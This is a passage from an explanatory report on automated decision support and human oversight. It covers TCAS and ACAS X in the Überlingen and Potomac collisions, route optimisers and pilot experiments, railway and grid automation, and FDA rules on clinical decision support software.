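| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to increase its climb |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

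The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when they received a TCAS instruction to climb. One pilot pointed out the "climb" instruction. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the first asked, "Descend?" The controller called again a few seconds later. Learmount, reporting on the investigation for the aviation press, notes that this second call may have confirmed their decision. Meanwhile, the 757's crew immediately followed their own TCAS instruction to descend.

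The aircraft collided because one crew rejected a correct TCAS instruction while the other complied. They hit about 1,100 feet below the altitude where both had been flying. If the 757's crew had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well beneath it. If both crews had obeyed, the aircraft would have moved apart vertically.

The controller and TCAS gave the Tupolev crew opposite orders seven seconds apart, and the controller spoke first, so it would be unfair to treat the crew's choice as simple disobedience. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that BFU found international rules on responding to TCAS ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. BFU also criticised training and safety management at Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller.

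An instruction that depends on another crew's actions can become wrong without any error in the original calculation. At Überlingen, the instructions at 21:34:56 for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend were good ones. Once the Tupolev kept descending, the 757 would have been safer climbing, but its TCAS did not reverse the instruction. Version 7.0 of the software could reverse instructions, but did not do so reliably when two aircraft were close in altitude and moving the same way, with one crew obeying and the other not. Version 7.1 added rules to recognise this situation, partly because of Überlingen and a near-collision in Japan in 2001, in which a crew had also manoeuvred against its instruction.

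### Washington, 29 January 2025

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) is the US accident investigators' final report on a night collision near Washington between a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a CRJ700 regional airliner, American Airlines flight 5342. The collision killed all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The airliner's crew never received a climb or descend instruction, whereas at Überlingen both crews received one and one crew rejected its own.

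The airliner was turning towards its runway, 448 feet above the ground, when its TCAS issued a spoken traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before impact. The helicopter was about a mile away. The crew did not acknowledge the alert aloud or discuss looking for the traffic. They were busy with the landing, and the alert did not include the helicopter's direction. To find the helicopter, a pilot would have had to study the cockpit display and then search outside in the dark. The crew had also learned not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

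No instruction followed because TCAS II blocks all resolution advisories below about 900 feet during a descent. The original designers set this limit because aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger needless instructions in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would allow a lower limit, but nobody changed it. The voice alert would have stopped at about 400 feet, so the crew nearly got no spoken warning.

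TCAS follows one set of rules, under which it gives different types of output at different heights. If the same two aircraft had been converging at 3,000 feet, it would probably have gone beyond alerting the crew to look for traffic and instructed them to climb or descend. The NTSB concluded that the crew would probably have followed such an instruction, and that doing so might have prevented the collision.

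The controller had also told the helicopter's crew about the airliner, and the instructor pilot twice reported traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. At the time of the first report, the airliner was 6.5 miles away and one of five approaching in the dark. A conflict alert sounded in the control tower 26 seconds before impact. The controller asked the crew whether they had the airliner in sight and then told them to pass behind it, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words. The pilots' tablets could display traffic, but no sound from them would have reached the pilots' helmets.

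The alerts and messages all required someone to find the right aircraft and judge where it was going, and nobody did so in time. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, the failure to act on evidence of the danger, and overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It listed the limits of the warning systems, including TCAS, only as a contributing factor.

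NTSB simulations suggest that a system using the position broadcasts of nearby aircraft could have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision, and a shorter version 35 seconds before. This would have helped the crew by giving them a direction to search and more time to search it. They would still have had to spot a dark helicopter against a city and decide how to respond.

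### ACAS X and its table of instructions

ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS. Engineers describe how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome would be, instead of writing a rule for each kind of encounter, and a computer works out the best instruction for every situation in advance. In flight, the system looks up the instruction in the resulting table. The NTSB describes ACAS X's models as based on machine learning, but the table does not change during flight.

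A simplified version of the problem has three parts:

- **The state, s,** is the situation at one moment: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are close horizontally, and any instruction already in force.
- **The action, a,** is what the system does next. It can stay silent or issue an instruction such as climb, descend or level off.
- **The cost, C(s, a),** is very large for a near-collision and small for an instruction. Reversing or strengthening an earlier instruction costs extra, because it confuses crews.

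Let V(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s onwards. The Bellman equation defines it in terms of the states that might come next:

V(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft are closest, where the penalty for each state is known, and works backwards one second at a time. It stores the action with the lowest total penalty in the table.

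An example with invented numbers shows why the calculation has to look ahead. Suppose a near-collision costs 10,000 and an instruction costs 10. Another aircraft is climbing towards yours but will probably level off below. If the system tells you to climb now, the remaining risk is 0.1%, so the expected cost is 10 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 20. If it waits five seconds, there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft levels off and you need no instruction. There is a 10% chance that it keeps coming, and then a late instruction leaves a risk of 1.5%. The expected cost of waiting is

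0.1 × (10 + 0.015 × 10,000) = 16.

The system therefore waits. Waiting avoids 90% of the instructions in such encounters but raises the risk of a near-collision from 0.1% to 0.15%. If the designers had set the penalty for an instruction at 2, the total penalty would be 12 for acting now and 15.2 for waiting, and the system would issue the instruction immediately.

The optimisation can find the best table for a given set of penalties, but people have to set those penalties by deciding how many needless instructions are worth one avoided collision. TCAS contains the same judgement, but it is spread across thresholds and special conditions, which makes it harder to find and argue about than in ACAS X. If designers set the penalty for issuing an instruction too low, crews will receive many needless ones and may stop obeying, as with the hospital alerts. Within ten nautical miles of Washington's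 airport, aircraft were receiving about 15 TCAS instructions a month around the time of the accident. TCAS often issues instructions when pilots are already keeping clear of each other by sight.

FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65% compared with TCAS. The studies simulated both systems in encounters based on real traffic, and no airline had experience with ACAS Xa that could confirm the results. The improvement on both measures suggests that TCAS's rules fell some way short of the best available balance between risk and alerts, so the designers could reduce alerts without accepting more risk.

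Engineers can verify the table by simulation. Because the table is fixed before takeoff, they can also check each entry directly by assuming that the pilot responds on time, letting the other aircraft make any manoeuvre within stated limits, and calculating whether the two could come too close. An entry that fails may be a mistake, or there may be no safe instruction for that position, so engineers have to compare it with the other possible instructions. Neither method tests assumptions that the model and the checks share. If both assume that crews obey within five seconds, the table can pass every test and still do badly when a crew obeys a controller instead.

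In NTSB's simulation of the Washington accident, ACAS Xa gave the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier than TCAS but issued no climb or descend instruction, because it has the same minimum heights for instructions. When the investigators allowed instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. That result comes from one encounter and does not account for the harm of telling crews to abandon landings unnecessarily. NTSB recommended that the FAA study lower limits before requiring them. ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, reduced the simulated risk by more than half without any change to the airliner's minimum heights.

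As of January 2026, no ACAS Xa system was in operation. Its technical standards had been ready since 2018, but Europe did not accept them until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they could not certify there. Manufacturers were allowed to keep producing existing TCAS designs, and no rule required airlines to switch. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new airliners and require existing ones to be retrofitted with it. The standards for the helicopter version were still unfinished.

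### When an instruction is better than information

Aviation relies on commands to prevent collisions. Crews can reasonably follow TCAS instructions without checking them only because others have already tested the system in millions of simulated encounters and it has been in service for decades. The icing experiment was different because its pilots could feel the aircraft shake and their aid was often wrong. A TCAS crew usually has nothing comparable to check an instruction against.

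Coordination makes the case stronger. Suppose each crew follows its instruction with probability q and otherwise goes the opposite way, and the two decide independently. The chance that they move in the same direction is

2q(1 − q).

If each crew independently either obeys its instruction or does the opposite, the chance that both aircraft climb or both descend is zero when both crews always obey. When each obeys 90% of the time, the chance is still 18%. At 50%, it is the same as if both crews chose at random. Real crews who reject an instruction often carry on as they were, which is less dangerous than going the opposite way, but it leaves the other aircraft to do all the avoiding. A crew that uses its own judgement therefore makes the other crew's instruction less reliable, even if that judgement seems sensible from its own cockpit.

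Even with perfect information about each other, two crews would still have to agree on which aircraft should climb and which should descend, and they might have 15 seconds to do it.

Few of the other systems meet these conditions. A doctor looking at a potassium of 6.8 may be in a hurry but usually has time to check earlier results, and no second doctor is about to do the opposite on the assumption that the first will comply. The recommendation to give insulin also relies on a blood sample, and blood samples give wrong readings far more often than aircraft altitude reports do. Urgency alone would not justify telling that doctor, or the police at Kenwood High School, to obey the system.

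## Optimised plans: rerouted flights and managed networks

A TCAS instruction covers one manoeuvre that takes less than a minute. Flight-planning software produces a route that takes hours to fly, and software for a railway or a power grid may have to arrange hundreds of linked actions at once. Such a plan can be wrong even though every line looks reasonable, as with the dialysis schedule in the potassium example.

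### What goes into a plan

An optimiser is software that searches for the plan with the lowest cost. It needs an objective, which defines what counts as a cost, and constraints, which rule some plans out. It also needs forecasts of things like weather or demand. If x is a plan and w is the forecast weather, the software looks for the permitted x that minimises

C(x, w).

A plan can be bad even when the calculation is perfect, because the objective or the constraints may be wrong. If the objective counts fuel but not missed connections, the plan will strand passengers to save a little fuel. A constraint may be missing because nobody has entered a railway platform's closure into the software. A constraint may also be too strict. For example, a ban on all turbulence can rule out a slightly bumpy route and leave only a dangerous one.

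Forecasts can be wrong too, but a good forecast also causes trouble if the software treats it as certain. To allow for uncertainty, the software would have to minimise the expected cost, as ACAS X does, here averaged over the possible weather:

Σ P(w) C(x, w).

Suppose a storm lies across a flight's path and there are three ways past it. The forecast is that a gap in the storm will stay open. (All the figures are invented.)

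| Route | Cost if the forecast is right | Chance that the storm blocks it | Extra cost if blocked | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the gap | $10,000 | 30% | $8,000 | $12,400 |
| Close round the edge | $10,600 | 20% | $5,000 | $11,600 |
| Wide round the edge | $11,200 | 0% | None | $11,200 |

Software that treats the forecast as certain compares only the first column of costs and picks the gap. Including the chance that the storm will spread reverses the ranking. The gap would be the cheapest route only if its chance of closing were below 15%.

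### Comparing a plan with plans nobody has drawn

An airline dispatcher who checks the route through the gap will find little wrong with it. Each leg follows a normal airway, the altitudes are sensible and there is enough fuel. The cost of $10,000 is also correct if the gap stays open. The route is a bad choice only compared with the wide route, which isn't on the screen.

With several flights, the comparison quickly becomes impossible by hand. If the storm affects ten flights and each has three possible routes, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible plans. The dispatcher can't judge each flight separately either, because the gap may fit only a few aircraft an hour, so moving one flight changes what is best for the others.

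A more practical check is to have the software produce an alternative plan. The dispatcher could ask for the best route that avoids the gap, and the software would return the close route for $600 more. A dispatcher knows enough about storms to decide whether that is worth paying, and doesn't need to know how the optimiser works.

### Thirty pilots and a route between two storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested whether airline pilots would notice a plan with much the same fault. Their 30 participants came from eight airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. The planning software used conventional optimisation, not machine learning, and ten pilots used each of three versions:

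- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route point by point on a weather map, and the software worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
- **On request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic.** The software had all these functions and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

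Every pilot handled the same four flights in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the route that the automatic version suggested, or one like it.

| Flight | Suggested route | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | North of the storm (reasonable) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | North of the storm (the best choice) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
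| Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two severe storms (poor) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of the storm (debatable) | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The San Antonio flight was the main test. The eastern route was poor because the storms on either side could grow and merge, and the software had treated the forecast as certain. Its default limits, which allowed no turbulence or rain, also contributed. When pilots relaxed these limits to allow light turbulence and rain, the software suggested a better route to the west.

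Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the poor route accepted it, while one of the ten who had only the sketching tool chose it. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. By a standard exact test, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would occur about 15% of the time even if the suggestion had no effect. The result for the Portland flight is less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.004), but the route suggested there was reasonable, so the result shows only that suggestions influence pilots.

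The pilots who accepted the eastern route did more than obey the software. In the automatic group, nine of the ten worked out at least two quite different routes in detail, compared with five of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes. Several drew the western route but rejected it solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the suggested route without asking how likely the storms beside it were to merge. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

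This makes "check the alternatives" rather weak advice, because these pilots did check one but judged it on a single drawback and kept the software's route by default.

Sketching made pilots think about uncertainty when they had to choose the next leg of the Portland flight. They were looking at a close-up of the map, where the shortest option ran near the edge of the storm. Several wondered aloud whether the storm might move, and six of the ten chose a route farther from it. Most pilots in the other two groups looked at the finished route on a national map and thought it seemed fine. Layton and colleagues say they had not predicted this difference.

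But planning one leg at a time can also go wrong. The one sketching pilot who chose the poor eastern route picked each next point to avoid the nearest storm and never compared whole routes. On the Oakland flight, four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots had not looked at the winds. Another pilot took the San Antonio flight round the east of the storms, using 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. An airline that withheld computed routes to keep its pilots alert would therefore waste time and fuel on ordinary days.

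The New Orleans flight had no single correct route. The southern route used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer, but it kept the aircraft clear of a storm moving north-east. A third of the pilots thought the extra safety was worth it. Pilots who give that safety a different weight than the optimiser does will call its plan wrong even when every forecast is correct.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the software compute the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south of it, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They warn that people might then fixate on those two routes and miss a better third one. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, added 27 dispatchers to the 30 pilots and concluded that an early suggestion can change how people assess the situation as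 well as how they compare the alternatives.

In practice, dispatchers don't always accept the software's suggestions. Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32% of them during a six-month trial of a route-planning system called Flyways that began in mid-2020, according to Aerospace America. That figure doesn't show whether they were right to reject the rest.

### When every aircraft diverts to the same airport

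The diversion study in *Beyond Recommendations* tested a different gap in the software's knowledge. The software ranked airports by a weighted score of factors such as fuel, weather and runway length. Engineers had tuned the weights by hand, so it did not use machine learning either. The 32 pilots flew in a simulator, split into four groups of eight. One group had only a table of facts about nearby airports. A second also received up to three recommended airports when an emergency began. A third had continuous support, which highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but recommended none of them. The fourth had continuous support, then recommendations once an emergency began.

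Each pilot handled an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, a passenger's heart attack on the way from Tenerife to Munich, and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before landing there. When Hamburg closed, the software's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg were also diverting to Hanover, which was running out of room. The software did not take traffic into account, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what appeared in the table.

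| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved in the engine failure, compared with the table alone |
|---|---|---|
| Table of facts only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant, using a one-sided test. The 95% confidence interval for that sixfold increase runs from 0.92 to 39, so its size is very uncertain. When some pilots asked what their airline would prefer, the researchers named Hanover as one of three acceptable airports, which gave those pilots another reason to choose it.

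It is harder to explain why the four pilots in the continuous-support group chose Hanover, because their software never recommended it. The software did mark slightly wet runways in red at other airports, including Berlin. Pilots considered the wet runways harmless, but several found the red hard to ignore. A highlight can therefore act as a mild recommendation against an option, even on a display meant only to inform.

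In the medical emergency, pilots with both continuous support and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone, though the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots with both had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone had to check the recommendation first. After the Hamburg closure, when nobody was in a hurry, the groups took about the same time to decide.

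Hanover was a good airport for any one of these flights, but not for all of them together. If 20 aircraft each ran the same software, it might send all 20 there. A central plan could divide them among Hanover, Berlin and Düsseldorf, which separate recommendations would not reliably do. The main reason to want a plan is that it links actions in this way, though those links also make it hard to check.

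### Power grids, railways and airspace

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is studying AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, networks in which one local decision affects many others. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the roles that organisations in these sectors have in mind for people and software. These are mostly proposals, not measured results.

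Power-grid engineers now work out how to relieve an overloaded line largely by hand, testing each idea in a simulation. The proposed assistant would recommend actions and learn from the engineers' responses. On railways, the options range from an assistant that explores new timetables with a controller to a system that reschedules trains by itself while a supervisor adjusts its priorities. Airspace supervisors decide when to split a region between more controllers or merge it again. Software could recommend a new division, carry one out once the supervisor agrees, or act alone and let people revise the result afterwards.

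The last of these arrangements goes beyond decision support, even if the plan is identical to the one that the software would have recommended.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission grid operator has put in a control room. The tool searches for several good but different plans and presents evidence for and against each, following Miller's evaluative AI. This gives engineers some of the alternatives they would otherwise have to think of themselves.

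Measured effects are easier to find for Automatic Route Setting, an older railway technology that British signal boxes have used since the 1980s. It compares trains' positions with the timetable, decides which train should go first at a junction and sets the route. Engineers wrote its algorithms, and it acts without waiting for approval, though a signaller can step in. A separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks conflicting routes, so a bad decision by the software should cause delays rather than a collision.

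In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested automatic route-setting with six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience. Each worked three 30-minute sessions in a simulator, one with automatic route-setting, one with preset routes that trains followed unless the signaller changed them, and one setting every route by hand. Halfway through each session, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station.

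| | Automatic route-setting | Preset routes | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance against the timetable | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Workload after the closure | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Minutes spent sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

Signallers performed better with either kind of automation than by hand, and they reported less work even after the closure. Performance did not differ significantly between automatic and preset routes, so preset routes, the simpler system, provided much of the benefit.

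The closure also produced the sharpest rise in workload with automatic route-setting. The signallers had to place electronic reminders around the platform to stop the software from sending trains there, and they spent several times as long on this as they did with the other two methods. In effect, they were adding a missing constraint to the optimiser. They knew about it because the researchers had announced the closure. A change that nobody announced would have been harder to catch, particularly for signallers who were sitting back, although some people sit back and still watch closely. (The time they spent doing so varied a great deal from one signaller to another.)

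The performance scores need careful interpretation. Each score covered a full half-hour, so the scores don't show how well the software coped after the closure. They also measured success against the timetable, which the software itself follows. A signaller who sensibly delayed a nearly empty train to protect a full one might have lost marks. Balfe and colleagues also had only 15 minutes to observe the effects of a closure that might disrupt a real railway all day.

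### Finding the error in time

A pilot who receives a wrong climb instruction may discover the mistake within seconds, but a route through a gap in a storm can look right for an hour, until the crew reaches the gap and finds it closed. By then the aircraft may not have enough fuel left to fly around the storm.

According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the success of human error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. For plans, the last of these shrinks with time. Mussi and colleagues use the term "Last Time To Decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline:

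last time to decide = deadline − lead time.

Suppose a power line will overload at 16:00 and a backup generator needs two hours to start, so engineers must decide by 14:00 whether to use it. If the plan left the generator off because the noon forecast was reassuring, and a new forecast at 15:00 shows the problem, the engineers have found the error an hour too late for the generator to help. A battery that responds in five minutes could still help, if the plan hasn't already emptied it. For a plan, d in the earlier formula must therefore include the chance that a remedy is still available.

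The delay can also be useful, because a plan that takes hours to carry out can change on the way. In the storm example, suppose the aircraft could begin on a course that suits both the gap and the wide route, then choose between them once its crew can see whether the gap has closed. If keeping both options open adds $300 to either route, the expected cost is

0.7 × $10,300 + 0.3 × $11,500 = $10,660.

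This is cheaper than committing to any of the three routes at the start, assuming that the crew can tell for certain at the fork and that the aircraft carries enough fuel for the longer route. But an optimiser that treated the forecast as certain would never propose it, because under that forecast the plan would only add $300 for an option that would not be used.

Some pilots in the 1994 experiment did something similar without being told to. One decided to start along a far western route while he kept looking for a better one, and noted that he could land at Albuquerque, El Paso or Dallas if necessary. Another chose a western route, knowing he might have to change it as the weather developed.

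Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out that some planning of air traffic flows happens up to seven days ahead, which gives people ample time to review the software's recommendations. But reviewers six days ahead have much the same weather forecast as the software did, so they can question its objective and constraints but have little basis for questioning the forecast. A second review, after a better forecast arrives and before the decision deadline, would be more likely to catch errors in the original forecast.

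Frequently reviewing a plan can cause problems in a network, because other people have made arrangements around it. Mussi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between flexibility and predictability. One aircraft can usually change its route over Texas without troubling anyone else much, but a railway controller who changes the order of two trains at a junction may delay others across the region, and neighbouring control centres then have to revise their own plans.

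## US medical software rules: informing or directing the doctor

In the US, software that gives doctors recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device only if its maker intends them to be able to review the basis for those recommendations and not rely mainly on the software. Similarly, an airline dispatcher can question a computed route only if there is time to do so and something to check the route against.

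If a piece of software is a device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and it is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. **Inputs.** The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
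2. **Medical information.** It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. **Recommendations.** It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. **Independent review.** It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

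The FDA applies these criteria to each function of a product, so one program can contain both exempt functions and device functions. Software that advises patients instead of professionals does not qualify for the exemption.

Several of the FDA's examples involve potassium. Software that turns the signal from a blood test into a potassium level is a device, because it processes a laboratory signal. Once the level is in the patient's record, it is medical information, and other software can use it without failing the input criterion. The FDA exempts, for example, software that flags a low potassium level when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. But software is a device if it assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote, because it names a specific treatment for an urgent decision. Software that read a potassium level of 6.8 and recommended insulin would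 probably be a device for the same reason.

### Lists and single answers

The statute does not say how specific a recommendation can be. In guidance issued in September, FDA (2022) accepted lists of options, including ranked lists, but said that software fails the recommendation criterion if it gives one specific diagnosis, treatment or instruction. The FDA reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) pointed out that the rule was new and categorical.

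FDA (2026) replaced this guidance on 6 January. Software that gives a specific output still fails the recommendation criterion, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This enforcement discretion covers, for example, software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would regulate it.

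Law firms have described this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that software with a single recommendation can now count as non-device software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, say that the software is still a device but the FDA is choosing not to regulate it, which is closer to the FDA's text. Developers get the same result for now, but the FDA could decide to regulate the software without any change in the law.

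In 2022, the FDA classed software as a device if it identified a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy. The 2026 guidance omits this example and lists as exempt similar software that uses the same information to tell the doctor that a patient belongs to the group for which a chemotherapy drug is approved. A doctor may see little difference between "this is the drug for the patient" and "this patient qualifies for the drug".

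Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The closest the FDA comes is an example in which software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The example does not specify how improbable they have to be or who decides. In the antibiotic example, a doctor could often choose between several reasonable drugs, and the FDA does not explain when the software may name only one.

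### Risk scores, urgent decisions and automation bias

In 2022, the FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so software that produced one failed the recommendation criterion. This classification was strange, since a score alone doesn't recommend an action. The 2026 guidance omits that classification and includes some scores among its examples of enforcement discretion, such as scores for the risk of future cardiovascular events, or of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant.

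A score that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is still a device that the FDA intends to regulate. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not say how far off the predicted event must be for software to avoid regulation. Software that uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure also remains a device, and the FDA gives no time period for that prediction.

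The FDA removed most references to urgency from its discussion of the recommendation criterion, and when it reissued the guidance on 29 January it deleted one that it had missed. But it still says, as it did in 2022, that software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Failing one criterion is enough to lose the exemption, so Covington is right that the overall approach has not changed. Two other firms make the change sound larger than it was. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that the FDA no longer automatically excludes software for time-critical decisions, and Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) concludes that the exemption has become wider.

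The FDA shortened its discussion of automation bias and moved it to the independent-review criterion, although Arnold & Porter also say the FDA removed it. The FDA still warns that urgency increases automation bias. It also kept its rule on single answers, but removed the reason it had given for the rule, which was that a single answer carries more risk than a list.

Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern with only one article, published in 2004, before smartphones were common. But later experiments have also found that wrong advice misleads doctors.

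### Five outputs under both versions

| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | Exempt if the doctor can review its basis | The same |
| Ranked list of treatments | Exempt if the doctor can review its basis and the decision is not urgent | The same |
| Single recommended drug | Device | Still a device, but the FDA will not enforce the requirements if no other option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
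| Sepsis risk score | Device | No clear answer for a score without an alarm, but probably a device if it guides urgent treatment |
| Image-based diagnosis | Device | Device |

The entries for drug-interaction alerts and ranked lists apply only to software that does not analyse images or signals. Software that ranks possible diagnoses from a scan is a device under both versions, even though it offers a list.

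The sepsis score is the hardest to classify. The FDA classes software as a device if it detects sepsis from a patient's records and sounds an alarm. A score that appears in the record without an alarm resembles the permitted cardiovascular score, but doctors would usually need to act on a high sepsis score soon. A score that estimated the risk of sepsis in the months after planned surgery would be easier to defend as non-urgent. The FDA gives no example of either kind of score.

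The FDA treats drug-interaction warnings and sepsis alarms differently, though both are alerts. It considers the form of the output, what the software concludes, and how soon the doctor has to respond.

### The argument over forced lists

When medical guidelines supported only one treatment, the 2022 rule left developers to either add options that no doctor should choose or accept regulation of their software as a device. Frier Levitt, another law firm, reports that critics considered the added options artificial. According to Covington, critics including the current chair of the Senate's health committee also argued that the FDA had imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

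Adding poor options to a list could also do harm, because they might look like reasonable alternatives. A doctor who always takes the first item on a ranked list is in effect following a single recommendation. In the sepsis-treatment experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians did no worse with one recommendation than with several options. This is some evidence against assuming that lists are safer, although the experiment concerned urgent treatment, which falls outside the exemption.

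The main argument against the change is that doctors most need alternatives when the software wrongly identifies only one option as appropriate. In the earlier HIV example, software with no record of the patient's fungal infection would identify only prompt drug treatment as appropriate. If it also listed "delay treatment if the patient has a fungal infection", the doctor might think to check for one.

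Gonzalez and Newberger are also concerned that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Suppose that FDA review would have reduced a program's error rate from 2% to 1%, and that doctors catch half of its errors. With review, 0.5% of outputs would be uncaught errors. Without it, doctors would have to catch 75% of the errors to achieve the same result. (These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out any patients who would benefit from getting the software sooner.)

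The FDA made the change without asking for public comments first. Arnold & Porter think opponents might be able to challenge it in court on those grounds.

### What independent review requires

For software to meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that its makers identify the intended users and patients, describe the data the software needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The FDA also recommends that the software show what is known about the particular patient and what is missing.

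Giving a list is not enough to meet this criterion. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It is a device because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient. In another example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten clinical sites offers follow-up options. It is also a device because it doesn't show which factors most influenced those options.

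The 2026 guidance puts more emphasis on giving doctors the most useful information without overloading them. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to allow less detailed disclosures, which would help companies protect their methods. Doctors may be more likely to read a short explanation, but it could leave out the detail that would reveal an error.

Software meets the criterion if it enables doctors to review the basis for a recommendation, whether or not they do. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it cites no study showing that doctors who can review the basis usually do.

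Studies of related questions give only limited support to that assumption. Many members of the public in Kornowicz's experiment did not always open the evidence, and in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice misled doctors even though they could consult other sources. By contrast, clinicians evaluated most of the sepsis alerts from TREWS, which prompts them to review the reasons for an alert. People therefore seem to review evidence more often when the software makes it part of the task. None of these studies compared doctors with and without the information the FDA recommends.

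A doctor can carefully review the basis for a recommendation and still miss an error in the data. In the potassium example, a doctor could check the guideline and the recorded result and find nothing wrong. The FDA's advice to show missing, corrupted or unexpected data could help if the software displayed the laboratory's warning about burst red cells. That advice would help less with errors of omission, because software that makes no recommendation gives the doctor no basis to review.

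### The international grid

The US exemption sorts software into devices and non-devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their approaches, proposed a graded scheme in 2014 in *Software as a Medical Device: Possible Framework for Risk Categorization and Corresponding Considerations*. It combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the role the software's information plays in the patient's care:

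| Condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients. Information used to treat or diagnose leads to action immediately or soon. Information that drives management guides the next test or treatment, or helps identify early signs of disease. Information that only informs management does not trigger action in the near term.

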